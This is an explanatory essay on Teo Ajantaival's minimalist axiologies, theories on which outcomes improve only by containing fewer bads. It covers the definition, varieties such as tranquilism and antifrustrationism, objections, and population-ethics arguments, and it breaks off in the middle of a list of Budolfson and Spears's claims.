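# Teo Ajantaival's minimalist axiologies: definition, varieties and objections

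## What does Ajantaival mean by a minimalist axiology?

A minimalist axiology is a theory of value on which one outcome can be better than another only by containing less of something bad, usually suffering. Joy, friendship and knowledge can still matter a great deal on such a theory, but they matter because they prevent or relieve something bad. The name is recent and comes from Teo Ajantaival, but the idea has roots in Buddhist and Epicurean thought.

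Ajantaival has degrees in psychology from the University of Helsinki, with minors that included mathematics and analytic philosophy. He developed the idea as a researcher at the Center for Reducing Suffering, a nonprofit organisation. Between May 2021 and November 2023 he published six essays on the subject, which he revised and collected in a book, *Minimalist Axiologies* (2024). His aim is to introduce and defend a whole class of views, including several he does not hold, and he says in the preface that he is not offering a new theory of wellbeing, morality or value. He holds a narrow view within that class: only consequences matter morally, only welfare matters among consequences, only experience counts towards welfare, and preventing unbearable suffering comes first. An objection to his view may therefore not apply to the others in the class.

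### Independent and relational value

Axiology is the branch of philosophy concerned with what is good or bad, and what makes one outcome better than another. An axiology is a particular answer to these questions. Most answers start by separating the value a thing has in itself from the value it has through its effects. A toothache seems bad even if it leads to nothing further, so its badness is independent, or "intrinsic" in the more common term. Money is useful only for what it brings about. Philosophers usually call this second kind of value "instrumental". Ajantaival calls it "relational" because, as he explains in *Minimalist views of wellbeing* (2023), people are inclined to add "merely" to "instrumental", as if anything valued for its effects were a tool of little importance.

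Relational value can be very large. For example, a nurse's life might contain 10 units of suffering, while the nurse's work spares other people 500 (the figures are invented). The life alone adds 10 units of suffering to the world, but with its effects included, it leaves the world 490 units less bad than it would have been. A minimalist can therefore call it a highly valuable life.

The distinction matters more in theory than in daily life. Ajantaival (2021), in *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives*, observes that people decide more efficiently when they treat health, autonomy or friendship as simply valuable, and he thinks they do well to keep doing so until two such values conflict. There is little reason to ask what the value of each depends on before then. A minimalist can deny that friendship has independent value and still feel the same way about friends.

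Ajantaival proposes a thought experiment to find out which kind of value an intuition is about. He asks how good a sealed black box could be if its existence had no effect on anything outside it. On a minimalist axiology, the box could not be good at all, whatever it contained. At best, it would contain nothing bad.

### The definition and its changes of wording

Minimalist axiologies "define betterness solely in terms of the absence or reduction of independent bads", according to the current wording in the book and on the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Minimalist Axiologies Series* page. Ajantaival adds that these views reject weighing independent goods against the bads because they hold that there are no independent goods.

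The definition leaves open how to compare bads with each other. Some minimalists would accept a case of agony to spare a great many people mild discomfort, while others would give the agony priority over any amount of discomfort. Ajantaival treats both as options in *New Book*, his 2024 announcement of the collection. The definition also leaves open what anyone ought to do. Ajantaival uses a separate term, "minimalist moral view", for a view about how to act or be that includes a minimalist axiology. Someone can accept the axiology and still hold that killing or lying is wrong whatever the consequences.

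Ajantaival's earlier definition was less strict. An early introduction to the essays, also titled *Minimalist Axiologies*, described minimalist axiologies as views whose "central conception of independent value" is "The less this, the better", a slogan the book keeps as a gloss. "Central" leaves room for some other conception of independent value, which the later word "solely" rules out. "This" suggests a single bad thing, whereas the later plural "bads" admits views that count several. The change fits Ajantaival's decision, mentioned in the announcement, to put less weight in the book on the advantages of having just one basic value, because most of its points hold equally well for views with multiple independent bads. The early introduction also called minimalist axiologies a "criterion of rightness", a phrase philosophers use for whatever makes an act right. This conflated the theory of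 value with the theory of action, which the later pair of definitions keeps apart.

In a 2019 forum post, *Why do you reject negative utilitarianism?*, Ajantaival wrote about "absolute negative utilitarianism", on which suffering is the only thing that matters in itself and everything else has value only through its effects on suffering. In 2022 he added a note referring readers to the new essays for a defence of "similar axiological views". In the book's preface he reports that people have called such views "purely negative" or "purely suffering-focused", and he replaces both labels with "minimalist". He does not argue against the old labels there, so his reasons have to be inferred from elsewhere in his writing. "Purely negative" suggests a view with no room for anything positive, while much of the book tries to show how much relational positive value such a view can recognise. "Purely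 suffering-focused" is too narrow for a class that includes views about frustrated preferences or violated autonomy. The word "utilitarianism" also ties the theory of value to one theory of right action.

A forum reader asked whether "minimizing" would have been a better word than "minimalist". Ajantaival agreed that it had advantages but worried that it sounded too tied to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes decide what is right. He also welcomes a second sense of "minimalist", which is that a theory that posits only suffering makes fewer basic assumptions than one that also posits an opposite to it.

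On Ajantaival's definition, an empty world and a population of untroubled people both contain no bads, so neither is better than the other. Ajantaival himself concludes that, considered apart from their effects, all populations of problem-free lives are about equally perfect, whatever their size. A popular shorthand for the definition, that the absence of bads is the only intrinsic good, is close and often harmless, but it is less precise and can mislead. If absence were itself an intrinsic good, there could be more or less of it. Ten billion untroubled people would contain ten billion instances of this good and an empty world would contain none, so the populated world would be better. Worse, enough untroubled people might make up for one person in agony, which minimalists deny.

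Knutsson and Vinding (2024), in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, make the same point about the quality of a single life. (Magnus Vinding edited Ajantaival's book, and Simon Knutsson's work is among its main sources.) They divide lives into flawed and flawless, rather than the usual negative, neutral and positive. No life can be better than a flawless one on this view, but flawlessness "is not good or positive in itself".

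### The offsetting premise

Ajantaival contrasts minimalist views with what he calls "good minus bad" or offsetting views, such as a hedonism that defines wellbeing as pleasure minus pain. As he states it, these views share the premise that a sufficient addition of independent goods can always counterbalance any independent bads, at least within the same life. The word "always" commits them to the claim that, however terrible the agony, some quantity of bliss would make up for it.

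If *G* is the total independent good in a life and *B* is the total independent bad, an offsetting view gives the life the value *G* − *B*. The premise is that for any *B*, however large, some *G* exceeds it. A simple minimalist view gives the life the value −*B*, which is at most zero.

To see the difference, suppose two lives have no effects on anyone else. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how to measure agony and bliss on one scale, and whether such a scale exists is part of the dispute.

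- Life A is untroubled from beginning to end. It contains no agony and no bliss, and scores 0.
- Life B contains agony worth −100 and bliss worth +150.

On the offsetting view, life B is worth −100 + 150 = +50, so it is better than life A. On the minimalist view, the bliss adds nothing, so life B is worth −100 and life A is better. If the agony were a thousand times greater, the offsetting view would still rank life B higher given more than 100,000 units of bliss, and the minimalist view would still rank life A higher. Ajantaival's version of the case is a "rollercoaster" life of unbearable agony and a great many goods, which on the offsetting premise has more wellbeing than a completely untroubled life.

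The example works only if the bliss in life B consists of what Ajantaival calls "non-relieving goods", which ease nobody's burden. If the happy periods in life B also soothed the bad ones, so that the agony came to −40 instead of −100, a minimalist would count the 60 units of relief as a real improvement, though life A would still be better by 40. The minimalist would not add any further value for the bliss itself.

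### Neighbouring views

At least three other positions can also prefer life A to life B while accepting that independent goods exist, so this preference alone does not make someone a minimalist. Readers new to the subject often confuse these positions with minimalism.

The mildest of them gives suffering extra weight. If each unit of agony counts double, life B is worth 150 − 200 = −50, and life A is better. But if the bliss in life B rises above 200, life B is better. This remains an offsetting view because bliss can still offset agony, although more of it is needed. Knutsson and Vinding call utilitarian views of this general type "weak negative", and note that others prefer "negative-leaning".

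A second position is that some suffering is so bad that no amount of good can outweigh it. Philosophers call such a view lexical, after the way a dictionary orders words, where later letters count only when the earlier ones tie. If the agony in life B is this bad, no amount of bliss can make life B better than life A. Someone with a lexical view may still think that a good holiday outweighs a stubbed toe. As Vinding (2020) points out in *On purported positive goods “outweighing” suffering*, a lexical view can allow pleasure to outweigh milder suffering or deny that it ever does. A minimalist can therefore adopt a lexical ranking of bads, but many lexical views are not minimalist.

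The view closest to minimalism is that of the philosopher Clark Wolf, who holds that happiness is good in itself but cannot compensate for misery. In *O Repugnance, Where Is Thy Sting?*, Wolf (2004) imagines six billion destitute people and a choice between two policies. One would give them all good lives, and the other would leave them as they are but bring a vast number of blissful new people into existence. Wolf thinks the second policy is no way to deal with misery, however large the new population. He rejects the assumption, which he calls commensurabilism, that wellbeing and ill-being can balance one another in a grand total. He instead ranks outcomes first by how much ill-being they contain, and prefers more wellbeing only when outcomes tie on ill-being.

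So Wolf's method gives the same answer as a minimalist axiology when comparing life A with life B. Wolf is writing about populations, so I treat each life here as a world with one inhabitant. Distinguishing Wolf's method from minimalism requires a third life. Suppose life C contains bliss worth +150 and no agony, that the bliss relieves nothing, and that the person in life A does not miss it.

| View | Life A or life B? | Life A or life C? |
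|---|---|---|
| Offsetting, equal weights | B is better | C is better |
| Offsetting, agony counts double | A is better, until the bliss in B passes 200 | C is better |
| Lexical, with goods | A is better, if the agony in B is extreme enough | C is better |
| Wolf | A is better | C is better |
| Minimalist | A is better | Neither is better |

The verdict in the last column distinguishes minimalism from other views. It is also the verdict critics have most reason to challenge, because many people will feel that a life of bliss without any agony must be better than a life that is merely free of trouble.

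Ajantaival's phrasing sometimes blurs this boundary. In the preface he writes that all minimalist views reject "intrinsic positive value whose creation could by itself counterbalance suffering elsewhere". Read literally, that would count Wolf as a minimalist, since he accepts intrinsic positive value and denies only that it counterbalances anything. The formal definition excludes him, and so does the essay on wellbeing, where Ajantaival lists Wolf's position, lexical views and minimalist views as separate ways of rejecting the offsetting premise. The stricter reading is therefore the better one. Wolf himself seems to keep a little distance from minimalism. In his endorsement on the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Minimalist Axiologies Book* page, he praises the work warmly while allowing for readers who "may have reservations about a thoroughgoing 'minimalist' theory of value".

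All of these views except the evenly weighted offsetting view can belong to suffering-focused ethics, a broad family of views that make reducing suffering a foremost priority. Knutsson and Vinding say that views can be suffering-focused to different degrees. They include views based on duties, rights or virtues, and views that prioritize reducing suffering only in politics. They find it plausible that nothing has positive value for its own sake, but they call the idea controversial and say that a suffering-focused view does not need it.

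Not every minimalist axiology belongs to that family, either, because the definition doesn't require the independent bads to be suffering. They could be frustrated preferences, unmet needs, false beliefs or acts of violence, alone or in combination. Ajantaival concedes in a note that a view concerned only with minimising human intervention in nature, or with avoiding the loss of unique information, might technically be minimalist, but he limits the essay to views that are impartial and concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings.

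## Which views does the label cover, and what does each one minimise?

Ajantaival sorts minimalist views of wellbeing by whether they accept the "experience requirement", the claim that something can harm a person only if it enters that person's experience. Experientialist views accept the requirement, and their minimalist versions define wellbeing as freedom from felt bads such as pain or distress. Extra-experientialist views reject it, so on these views a broken promise can make someone's life worse even if that person never finds out.

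Most philosophers seem to reject the requirement. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of English-speaking philosophers, 53% of 967 respondents leaned towards objective list theories (Ajantaival 2023, *Varieties of minimalist moral views*). These theories hold that things such as knowledge or health are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. 19% leaned towards theories based on desires or preferences, and 13% towards hedonism or other experientialist views. The survey had no question about minimalist versions, so these figures are not evidence that philosophers would give up independent goods.

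### Views about experience

In the Buddhist version, the bad is *dukkha*, a Pāli word that covers suffering, dissatisfaction and unease. The best state is the complete ending of dukkha, and pleasure, like everything else, is good for someone only if it contributes to that ending. Ajantaival takes this view from the philosopher Daniel Breyer, who attributes it to "at least the Pāli Buddhist tradition" and calls it the Nirodha View, after the Pāli word for cessation.

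Breyer (2015), in *The Cessation of Suffering and Buddhist Axiology*, calls the cessation of suffering "the sole intrinsic good", which fits the minimalist label awkwardly because minimalists deny that there are any intrinsic goods. The mismatch may be only verbal, if Breyer means that nothing matters in itself except how much suffering there is. But Buddhist minimalism is also just one contested reading of the tradition. Breyer presents his reading as a new one, against the dominant interpretations of Buddhist ethics. Baker, in *Theravāda Buddhism, Finite Fine-grainedness, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, instead treats awakening as a good that contributes to welfare. Vélez de Cea (2011) finds a pluralistic approach to virtue in early Buddhism, which is harder to reconcile with a single source of value.

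For the Greek philosopher Epicurus, the bad is bodily pain and mental disturbance. His followers distinguish two kinds of pleasure. Kinetic pleasure is the active removal of a pain, as when a hungry person eats, and static pleasure is the contentment that remains once the pain has gone. On this view, nothing is better than static pleasure, and Gloor quotes Epicurus as saying that people free of pain "no longer stand in need of pleasure". This is easier to believe if "pain" includes boredom, loneliness, longing and feelings of meaninglessness, as it does in a list that Ajantaival borrows from Knutsson. However, Epicurus also calls pleasure our "primary native good", so a minimalist has to add that Epicurus uses "pleasure" to mean only the absence of trouble.

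Roger Thisdell, a meditator, reaches a stricter view by observing his own mind. Ajantaival, summarising interviews and conversations with him, reports that Thisdell finds some unpleasant "contraction" in every experience. People feel better as the contraction eases, and what they call pleasure is a comparison they make once some of it has gone. The best state is therefore one with no experience at all, which meditators report reaching at moments in deep practice. On this view, a conscious life can be nearly, but never completely, free of bads. The evidence is one trained observer's introspection. Thisdell thinks many experienced meditators would agree that complete peace is the highest state, but might not compare the value of isolated mental states as he does.

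Lukas Gloor's tranquilism draws on Buddhist and Epicurean ideas and has the most exact definition in this group. In *Tranquilism*, Gloor (2017) holds that a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone "if and only if she has no craving for change". A craving is a consciously felt need for the present experience to be different. It can come from thinking about something pleasant, as when a smoker imagines a cigarette, or from noticing something unpleasant, as when a shoe pinches. The stronger the craving, the worse the moment. Intense pleasure, meditative calm and absorption in music can all be free of cravings, and when they are, none is better than another.

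Pleasure is still very useful on this view, because it fills a person's attention and keeps cravings away. Gloor imagines someone lying in bed at three in the morning, warm and half asleep, who learns that the most intense pleasure of their life is available nearby. Getting there would take a minute's walk through the cold, and they would not remember the pleasure the next day. A hedonist might think something is wrong with a person who does not want to go. Gloor thinks it is fine to stay in bed, unless thoughts of the pleasure start to make the person less comfortable there.

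The object of a craving does not matter either. An office worker may long to be at the beach, then forget about it while enjoying a conversation with a colleague. Gloor thinks this removes the problem, even though the worker never got to the beach.

Two apparent counterexamples help to clarify the definition. Some depressed people are miserable but feel no drive to change anything, which looks like a bad state without a craving. Gloor replies that they do feel a need for things to be different and lack only the motivation or hope to act on it. Someone happily planning a holiday seems to want something and yet feel good. Gloor replies that this anticipation is not a craving, because the person feels no need to escape the present moment. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely heavily on introspection, and Gloor allows that people who often feel such eager anticipation may be less drawn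 to tranquilism.

Tranquilism is also narrower than a minimalist axiology. It evaluates moments of experience, not whole lives, and Gloor says repeatedly that it is not a standalone moral theory. He leaves open whether achieving one's goals is valuable in itself. Someone could therefore accept all of tranquilism, add that great achievements are independent goods, and hold an offsetting view. Ajantaival acknowledges this limited scope in a note. Gloor's definition also leaves out the idea that dreamless sleep is an optimal state, which he adds as a natural extension.

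### Views about more than experience

The philosopher Christoph Fehige locates the bad in frustrated preferences. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, assumes that the value of a world depends only on its preferences and whether they are satisfied. He then compares having a satisfied preference with not having the preference at all. He argues that the two are equally good, and names this position antifrustrationism. If *w* is the strength of a preference, the possibilities look like this:

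- no preference: 0
- a satisfied preference: 0
- a frustrated preference: −*w*

Fehige gives the satisfied preference no positive value, whereas an offsetting view would give it a value of +*w*. Ajantaival quotes him as saying, "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences." On his view, the best state is one without frustrated preferences, and pleasure matters as one of the things people want.

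Gloor notes that antifrustrationism has a similar structure to tranquilism, but the two can imply different things about the same case. On Fehige's view, people can have preferences they are unaware of, because a preference depends on the attitude they would have towards something if they fully pictured it. Distraction can therefore end a craving without ending a preference. If the office worker would still rather be at the beach, that preference remains frustrated, however enjoyable the conversation is.

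Ajantaival finds a similar view in a 1980 essay by Peter Singer, who wrote that creating unsatisfied preferences is like "putting a debit in the moral ledger", which satisfying them "merely cancels out". But Singer is not a good example of a minimalist. The remark is only about preferences, and Ajantaival notes that Singer also favoured combining preference utilitarianism with classical utilitarianism, which treats pleasure as an independent good. Singer later moved closer to the classical view. In a 2014 book with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, which Gloor quotes, he defended the judgement that pleasure is good simply as a state of consciousness.

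A third view starts from the work of the philosopher Johann Frick, who thinks our reasons to give people wellbeing are conditional on their existence. Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, compares having children with making promises. Someone who makes a promise has a reason to keep it, but being able to keep a promise is no reason to make it. Likewise, Frick thinks we have a reason to ensure that any person we create has a life at least worth living. We can comply with that reason just as well by creating nobody. Frick sets out the same approach in a journal article, *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020).

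Ajantaival suggests reading Frick's view, by analogy with Fehige's, as minimising violated interests. The best state would then be one without violated interests, and pleasure would matter where it serves someone's interests.

This is a coherent minimalist view, but Frick doesn't hold it. In the dissertation he takes no position on what wellbeing consists in, and he thinks that enough goods in a person's life can compensate for the bads in it, which minimalists deny. He also describes the standard for wellbeing as "upwardly and downwardly unbounded", so that for any happy life there could be a happier one that meets the standard better. A minimalist needs a flawless life from which to measure shortfalls, and no life is flawless by an unbounded standard. Frick also argues that humanity has value for its own sake, which gives each generation a reason to help it survive. Minimalists can use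 his idea of conditional reasons without counting him as a minimalist.

Objective list theories are the easiest to convert into a minimalist form. Vinding's *Minimalist versions of objective list theories of wellbeing* keeps roughly the usual list but turns each good into the absence of a bad. For example, lack of autonomy makes a life worse, while full autonomy can only bring it up to an untroubled level. Vinding treats health in the same way, and virtue as the absence of vice. The best state has none of the bads on the list. Pleasure has no independent value, though it may help to prevent some of these bads. Vinding does not argue for such a theory, and says it is not necessarily the kind he finds most plausible.

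The conversion works better for some items than for others. Complete health is a fairly clear upper limit, but it is hard to say what complete knowledge or achievement would be. Almost everyone lacks most of the knowledge there is, and few people would call it a misfortune never to have learned the rules of a particular sport. A minimalist list therefore needs some account of which gaps in a life are bad for the person.

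These views can also be combined. Ajantaival describes a hybrid on which experiences, preferences, interests and objective conditions each affect wellbeing independently. A simpler example is the philosopher Matti Häyry's view, which aims to reduce pain, anguish and "dwarfed autonomy". Hybrids can accommodate more intuitions, but they lack an advantage that Ajantaival claims for many minimalist views, a single measure of value. Someone who counts both agony and lost autonomy has to decide how much of one is as bad as a given amount of the other.

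### Three cases

The differences are easiest to see in particular cases. The table shows only how bad each event is for the person concerned, on the assumption that the undiscovered betrayal never changes how the victim feels.

| Case | Tranquilism | Antifrustrationism | Minimalist objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain without any wish for it to end | Not bad | Bad only if the person would prefer to be without it after fully picturing it | Bad if pain is on the list |
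| A betrayal never discovered | Not bad | Bad if the victim prefers not to be betrayed | Bad if betrayal is on the list |
| A painless early death that leaves a life's project unfinished | Not bad | Bad if the person wanted to live or to finish the project | Bad if early death or unfinished projects are on the list |

The first case may be real, since people with pain asymbolia report that they feel pain but that it does not bother them. Gloor thinks this supports tranquilism, provided the reports are accurate, because there seems to be no reason to prevent such pain for its own sake. But Ajantaival points out that some other experientialists think an unpleasant experience is bad whatever the person's attitude to it. On their view, asymbolic pain would be bad if it is still unpleasant.

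In the table, both antifrustrationism and the objective list count the early death as bad, but for different reasons. Suppose the project was a novel that the person had lost all interest in years before dying. The death then frustrates no preference to finish the novel, though it may frustrate a preference to go on living. An objective list could still count the unfinished novel as bad for the person. On Vinding's version, early death could also be an objective bad in itself, not only because of what it prevents.

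Tranquilism's implication about death depends on Gloor's extension of the theory to unconsciousness. This implication concerns only the value of experiences, and Gloor allows other moral reasons, such as respect for a person's goals, to override it.

### What the views have in common

All these views place an upper limit on how good a life can be, leaving aside its effects on others. For Gloor, a life reaches the limit when it has no cravings, and for Fehige, when it has no frustrated preferences. A need that arises and is fully met leaves a person no better off than if it had never arisen. None of the views gives pleasure independent value.

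But the shared structure settles less than it seems to. Suppose an offsetting theory treats autonomy as a good that ranges from 0 to a maximum of *M*. A life with autonomy *g* and suffering *b* has the value *g* − *b*. The minimalist version treats missing autonomy as a bad, so the same life has the value

−(*M* − *g*) − *b* = (*g* − *b*) − *M*.

The two values always differ by *M*, so both theories rank any two possible lives for the same person in the same order. If extra autonomy can make up for some agony on the first theory, it can also do so on the second, where missing autonomy and agony are both bads. The theories differ over where zero lies. A life with full autonomy and no suffering is worth *M* on the offsetting theory and 0 on the minimalist one, which matters when deciding whether to create new lives.

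A minimalist could count the absence of bliss as a bad. A blissful life would then be better than one merely free of pain, and enough bliss could make up for agony. None of the views Ajantaival surveys includes this bad, but his definition does not rule it out. So the claim that bliss cannot compensate for agony depends both on rejecting independent goods and on which bads a minimalist accepts.

### Where negative utilitarianism belongs

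Minimalist axiologies are theories of value, not of right action. People often confuse minimalism as a whole with negative utilitarianism, which is a theory of right action. Strict negative utilitarianism combines a minimalist axiology about suffering with consequentialism. Weaker forms that accept independent goods are not minimalist.

Writers also use the name for views about bads other than suffering. The website Socrethics describes a "negative preference utilitarianism" that minimises frustrated preferences and is based on antifrustrationism. Vinding suggests that a negative utilitarian could instead minimise the bads on an objective list. An objection to minimising suffering may not apply to either view.

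Ajantaival uses a branching diagram to show how many moral views can include a minimalist axiology. It involves four choices:

1. Do only consequences determine what is right, or do duties, character and relationships matter as well?
2. If only consequences matter, is welfare the only part of them that counts? A minimalist could hold that a murder or betrayal makes an outcome worse in itself, apart from its effects on welfare.
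3. If only welfare counts, does it depend only on experience?
4. Should people work out the consequences of each act separately, or should they mostly follow rules that tend to work well and save detailed calculation for rare, important decisions? The second approach is called multi-level consequentialism.

Ajantaival complains that critics often take the narrowest option each time and then reject minimalism because of the result. Few philosophers seem to hold even the first part of that combination, since only about a fifth of respondents in the same PhilPapers survey favoured consequentialism exclusively.

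A minimalist axiology can also be combined with deontology, on which some acts are wrong even when they lead to better outcomes. Suppose a doctor could spare a patient some distress by lying about a diagnosis. A minimalist axiology about suffering implies that, all else equal, the outcome with less distress is better. A doctor who accepts it along with a duty not to lie would still tell the truth, but would try to do so in the least distressing way. Ajantaival adds that a minimalist deontologist would treat fulfilling a duty as simply not failing at it. On this view, years of honesty could not offset a later lie.

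Virtue ethics would focus on the doctor's character and on becoming free of vices such as dishonesty and cruelty. Care ethics, which bases obligations on relationships and people's dependence on one another, would focus on what this particular patient needs. The patient might care more about knowing the truth than about avoiding distress, so Ajantaival thinks care ethics goes naturally with a minimalist view based on preferences.

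A minimalist axiology allows these combinations, but they do not help someone who takes the narrowest option on the first three choices. That person must rely on the last choice to answer the charge that minimalism recommends terrible acts. Ajantaival argues that even this narrow view, in its multi-level form, would give a lot of weight to autonomy, cooperation and nonviolence because of their effects.

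## Why reject independent goods, and does population ethics support doing so?

Ajantaival argues mostly against the offsetting premise, the idea that enough good can make up for any bad. He thinks its supporters have rarely defended it properly. Vinding makes the same complaint, finding little to justify the premise in the classic utilitarian works of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, or in the 2014 book by de Lazari-Radek and Singer.

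Vinding also asks what it means for pleasure to "outweigh" suffering. Suppose a crowd in the Colosseum enjoys watching the torture of one man. On the offsetting premise, a large enough crowd would make the torture worthwhile, even if the man is certain throughout that nothing could make up for it. Both minimalist and offsetting views need a way to compare bads with each other, as a doctor does when treating a crushed hand before a sore throat, but offsetting views also need a way to compare bads with goods.

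Supporters of independent goods can point to ordinary choices. The philosopher Toby Ord (2013), in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, observes that people sprint for a bus to reach the theatre on time, and that such trades can improve their lives. A minimalist can answer that the play relieves boredom or loneliness, so the trade is between one bad and another. Even if that answer fails, such choices suggest at most that pleasure can outweigh mild suffering, while the premise covers suffering of any severity, including torture.

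But someone can reject the premise and still believe in independent goods, as Wolf does. Minimalists therefore need a further argument that there are no such goods.

### Does suffering have an opposite?

Vinding (2022), in *A phenomenological argument against a positive counterpart to suffering*, argues from how experiences feel that suffering has no positive counterpart. He accepts that joy, awe and gratitude exist and can be intense, but denies that anything in how they feel makes them the opposite of suffering. He compares suffering to noise. A room can get quieter until it is silent, but no quieter, and Vinding thinks an experience likewise cannot be further from suffering than completely free of it. He asks readers to search their own experience for a quality that would count as "anti-suffering", and reports finding none himself.

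One possible basis for a zero point between negative and positive experiences is that pleasant experiences attract people and unpleasant ones repel them. Vinding replies that approach and avoidance depend on the alternatives. A mildly hungry person leaves slightly mouldy berries alone, while a starving person eats them. This behaviour reveals a ranking from worse to better, but not a point above which experiences are positive.

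He also suggests why so many people believe in positive states. Moving from −5 to −1 is a gain of four units, and someone who never noticed the original discomfort may mistake −1 for a state above zero. Intense pleasure can crowd out many small troubles at once, so it does not feel like relief from any one of them. People who are used to positive and negative numbers may also expect experience to have a positive half.

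This argument is weakest where it moves from claims about feelings to claims about value. Joy could be good without being the opposite of suffering. Vinding cites psychological research suggesting that pleasant and unpleasant emotions are partly independent, but that finding is also compatible with pleasure being a good of its own kind.

Vinding considers the objection that his argument could also be used against him. If joy is not the opposite of suffering, then suffering is not the opposite of joy, and a critic could start from the value of joy and doubt that suffering can outweigh it. He answers that suffering is a problem for whoever has it, while a lack of joy need not be a problem for anyone. He adds that suffering feels bad in itself, but that joy, on close inspection, does not feel good in itself. The first answer comes close to assuming minimalism, and the second relies on introspection,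 when people disagree about what introspection shows.

In a draft called *Undisturbedness as the hedonic ceiling*, Knutsson (2022) defends the more exact claim that no experience feels better than a completely undisturbed one. To be undisturbed in his sense, an experience must be free from more than a hundred kinds of unpleasant feeling, including boredom, regret, bodily tension and any sense that something ought to be better.

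To refute Knutsson, a critic needs a completely undisturbed experience and another that feels better. One traditional example is a person who is warm, full and not thirsty, and then greatly enjoys a chocolate. Knutsson replies that a warm, full person can still be bored or worried, and that the chocolate may relieve this. He doubts that ordinary people ever have completely undisturbed experiences. When he stands still and pays attention, he notices some discomfort in the soles of his feet. Other people may overlook such feelings because they are faint or always there.

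A critic can try to stipulate that there are no disturbances. The critic starts with two experiences that include the same slight discomfort, one of which also includes the taste of a delicious dessert. The one with the dessert seems to feel better, and the dessert should presumably still make a difference if the discomfort is removed from both. Knutsson replies that a dessert normally improves an experience by relieving something, such as hunger or dissatisfaction. When there is nothing to relieve, he thinks the taste no longer makes the experience feel better, although people naturally expect it to.

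Two of Knutsson's correspondents raised a harder objection, which does not require a perfectly undisturbed experience. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the disturbances that a calm person fails to notice make the experience 2 units worse, and that hearing a favourite piece of music feels 20 units better than being calm. Removing the hidden disturbances would bring the calm person to 0, but the music would bring them to +18. A defender of the ceiling has to say that the hidden disturbances are much larger, or that the music feels less good than it seems. Knutsson does describe the disturbances he notices in himself as "substantial", but it is harder to believe that people who notice none have equally large ones.

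Knutsson says he only wants to show that the idea is not easily refuted, and he succeeds. But the idea is about how experiences feel, not what has value, so like tranquilism it leaves room for independent goods such as achievement.

### Pleasures that seem to relieve nothing

Simmons (2021) gives the clearest examples in support of independent goods in *A Thousand Pleasures are Not Worth a Single Pain*, an article about Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century philosopher who held that all pleasure is merely the end of a pain or a want. Simmons describes someone who wakes from a peaceful sleep to beautiful music, and a child who watches in awe as a vendor spins cotton candy. A person may also try a food they had no desire to eat and enjoy it. None of these people seems to have had a pain or desire that the pleasure removed. Simmons adds that some goods may not be experiences, such as living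 virtuously without taking pleasure in it.

These examples are a serious problem for Schopenhauer's claim that every pleasure satisfies an earlier desire. Knutsson can answer them by saying that the music clears away a grogginess the sleeper never noticed. But a defender can say something like this about any pleasure, so no example could count against the theory. The theory therefore needs other support, and Knutsson, Vinding and Ajantaival all appeal to its simplicity. Simplicity is a modest advantage when many people believe they are directly aware of what the simpler theory leaves out.

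Ord tests the value of happiness more directly by imagining a utopia full of love, excitement and joy, with no suffering. Something threatens to reduce its inhabitants to lives in which the only pleasures are mild ones, muzak and potatoes. If only suffering matters, it makes no difference whether this happens, a view Ord calls "devastatingly callous".

A minimalist can reply that Ord's description suggests boredom and regret, which are bads. Vinding makes this point about a similar case, in which people are "not particularly happy" and keep "muddling on". He thinks the case is much less convincing if everyone in it feels perfectly untroubled. Changing Ord's example in the same way makes the loss look less terrible. Many people would still think that something valuable had been lost, and a minimalist has to say that they are mistaken.

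### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

Since introspection doesn't settle the matter, much depends on what the theories imply about whole populations. Population ethics is the study of moral questions about how many people will exist and who they will be. Its best-known problem is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, which follows from judging populations by their total wellbeing. For any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are "barely worth living". If the ten billion have lives worth +100 each, more than a trillion lives worth +1 would have a higher total.

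Minimalists avoid this conclusion because they do not count lives barely worth living as small goods that add up. If those lives are completely untroubled, the two populations are equally good. If the barely worthwhile lives contain some suffering or frustration and the excellent lives do not, the smaller population is better.

Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion may not be much of an advantage. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 others agree that a theory can imply the conclusion and still be adequate. Some of them argue that intuitions about such enormous populations are unreliable.

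The Very Repugnant Conclusion is harder to accept, because it adds terrible lives to the larger population. Consider two worlds:

- World 1 has 1,000 lives at +100.
- World 2 has 10,000 lives at −100 and *N* lives at +1.

Total wellbeing is 100,000 in World 1 and *N* − 1,000,000 in World 2, so World 2 is better on a view that simply adds up wellbeing once *N* exceeds 1,100,000. Ajantaival writes that World 1 would be better on every minimalist axiology. On a simple minimalist view, World 1 scores 0 if its people are untroubled, and World 2 scores at most −1,000,000 however large *N* is.

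It matters that the people in World 1 are untroubled. On an offsetting view, a life at +100 could contain 1,100 units of pleasure and 1,000 of suffering. A thousand such lives would contain 1,000,000 units of suffering, as much as the terrible lives in World 2. If World 1 contained any more suffering than that, a simple minimalist view would rank World 2 higher, provided World 2's lives at +1 were untroubled.

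Ajantaival argues against offsetting views by pointing to the same feature. Each life at +1 in World 2 might be a "rollercoaster" of 10,000 units of agony and 10,001 of bliss. Every life in World 2 could therefore contain unbearable agony, and World 2 would still count as the better world on these views.

However, people may reject World 2 mainly because they object to a vast number of trivial benefits outweighing suffering, rather than to offsetting suffering with happiness at all. We can separate these explanations by replacing the lives at +1 with a million lives at +100. Someone might accept this version and still reject World 2. That person objects to adding up tiny benefits, not to offsetting, and has no particular reason to become a minimalist.

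### The extended conclusion and its minimalist counterpart

Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears, who also signed the joint statement, argued in a 2018 working paper that theories of value cannot escape this kind of result. They discuss welfarist axiologies, which rank outcomes only by how well off individuals are. Ajantaival (2022), in *Minimalist extended very repugnant conclusions are the least repugnant*, quotes their three claims:

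1. No leading welfarist axiology can avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion.
2. No other welfarist axiology in the literature can avoid an extended version of it.
3. The extended version is just as repugnant as the original.

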